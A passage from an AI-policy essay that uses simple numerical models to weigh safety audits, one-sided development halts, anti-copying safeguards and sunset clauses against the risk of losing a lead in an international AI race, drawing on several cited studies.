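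For audits, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent after the developer's own tests and is proportional to the number of serious faults left in the model. On the earlier assumptions, with a rival's safe win valued at 0.2, a month's delay is worth accepting if it cuts the risk by at least 3.9 percentage points. The auditors would have to find at least 39 percent of the faults the developer had missed, and the developer would have to fix them. If an audit took only a week, about 8 percent would be enough. Nobody knows what share of these faults real auditors could find. A government could find out cheaply by planting faults in test models before making audits compulsory. It should also watch whether audits delay the next model or only the release of the finished one.

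A legislature might find an audit requirement hard to repeal, because auditing firms would defend it, and large developers might too if it burdened smaller competitors more. Reporting duties have fewer defenders. Legislatures can also loosen AI laws, at least before they take effect, as New York and Colorado have done.

A one-sided halt is legally the easiest of the three to reverse, because an official can lift it in a day, but it is also the hardest to test safely. Gan's results depend heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader, and by the simple formula used earlier, a brief halt wouldn't be enough to find this out. If the follower is six months behind, a one-month halt leaves 84 percent of the gap if the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader, and 83 percent if it gets none. The difference is only about two days of lead, because the follower has hardly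 begun to run out of things to copy.

After three months the difference would still be only 16 days, and after six months a follower that copied nothing would have caught up. A government that waited for clear evidence could lose its whole lead in the meantime.

Blocking the copying while the leader keeps working would be a safer experiment. If the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader and new safeguards stop half of that, then by the same formula the gap would widen by about two months in half a year. If the follower was copying nothing to begin with, the gap would stay the same. Anthropic's October safeguards are a partial version of this experiment, although the tighter chip controls will make the results harder to interpret.

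A government that ordered a halt could state in the order what would end it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies one strategy in which the leading firm races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The rival races throughout. A country could end its halt before its rival caught up, say when the rival was three months behind. That would limit the country's loss if it had misjudged how much the rival copies, provided it could measure the gap.

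### Acting early when rules persist

Krishnan's regulatory ratchet, the tendency of rules to expand, is a reason to be wary even of sensible rules, though he supports it with examples rather than a count of how often this happens. He wants rules to be highly specific and to have a visible return, so that they don't fill an "invisible graveyard" of things that nobody got to build. But a theft that a rule prevents is as invisible as a product that it prevents, so requiring a visible return would also exclude some good security rules.

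Alexander also recognises that some of his opponents may accept that present rules are harmless but think it "better to cut the safety movement out at its root" before it asks for more. This is a coherent reason to oppose a mild law, but it depends on a prediction about later laws, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

A rule's persistence matters most when the rule is a gamble that one may want to stop. Suppose a rule has a 10 percent chance of saving 30 days of lead a year and a 90 percent chance of losing five. On average it loses 1.5 days a year. Suppose also that a year's experience would show which kind of rule it is. If the legislature would then certainly repeal a bad rule, trying it gains an average of 10.5 days over five years, because a good rule would save 150 days in that time and a bad one would lose only five before repeal. If repeal is impossible, trying the rule loses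 an average of 7.5 days. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of repealing a bad rule is above about 42 percent.

If another government will run the same trial first, waiting for its results is slightly better, by 12 days. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and a federal legislator could learn from it before copying it. But waiting is also risky, because nobody can take back model weights stolen in the meantime. Waiting to impose a halt is worse still, because in Gan's simulations one-sided delays late in the race raised the global risk, while a pause at the start lowered it.

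All of this assumes that legislators learn something during the year, which they won't if nobody measures the delay or tests the security. In that case, the gamble loses 1.5 days a year for as long as the rule lasts. A law meant as an experiment should therefore fund the measurements.

The rule could also expire unless the legislature renews it. A bad rule would then end without a repeal vote, and in the example the trial would be worthwhile even if a good rule had only a one in eight chance of renewal. The risk is that the renewal vote comes when a rival is close behind and developers are pressing hardest to drop their tests.
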